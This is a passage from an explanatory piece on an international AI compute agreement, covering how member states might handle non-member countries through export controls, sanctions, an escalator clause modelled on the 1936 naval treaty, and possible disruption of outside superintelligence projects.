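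### Countries outside the agreement

Without worldwide enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between the United States and China to hold only until the next closest developer overtakes them, probably within a couple of years, even if both countries comply. They propose attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressuring those that refuse with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

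Export controls are a stronger tool than the naval powers had, since most countries could build warships but very few can make advanced chips. They also hurt the outsider more than the members, which makes the threat credible. But they do little about chips a country already has, and they encourage it to make its own. A country could also download a published model or copy a published method without importing anything.

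Members could respond to a determined outsider with an escalator clause like the one of 1936. If the outsider assembled 200,000 chips, for instance, each member could inform the others and then raise its cap by a set amount. That would keep members from leaving in panic, but it would restart some of the race that the agreement was meant to stop. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would be prepared to disrupt a project to develop superintelligence. Disrupting a project in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so members would have good reason to offer that country better terms first.
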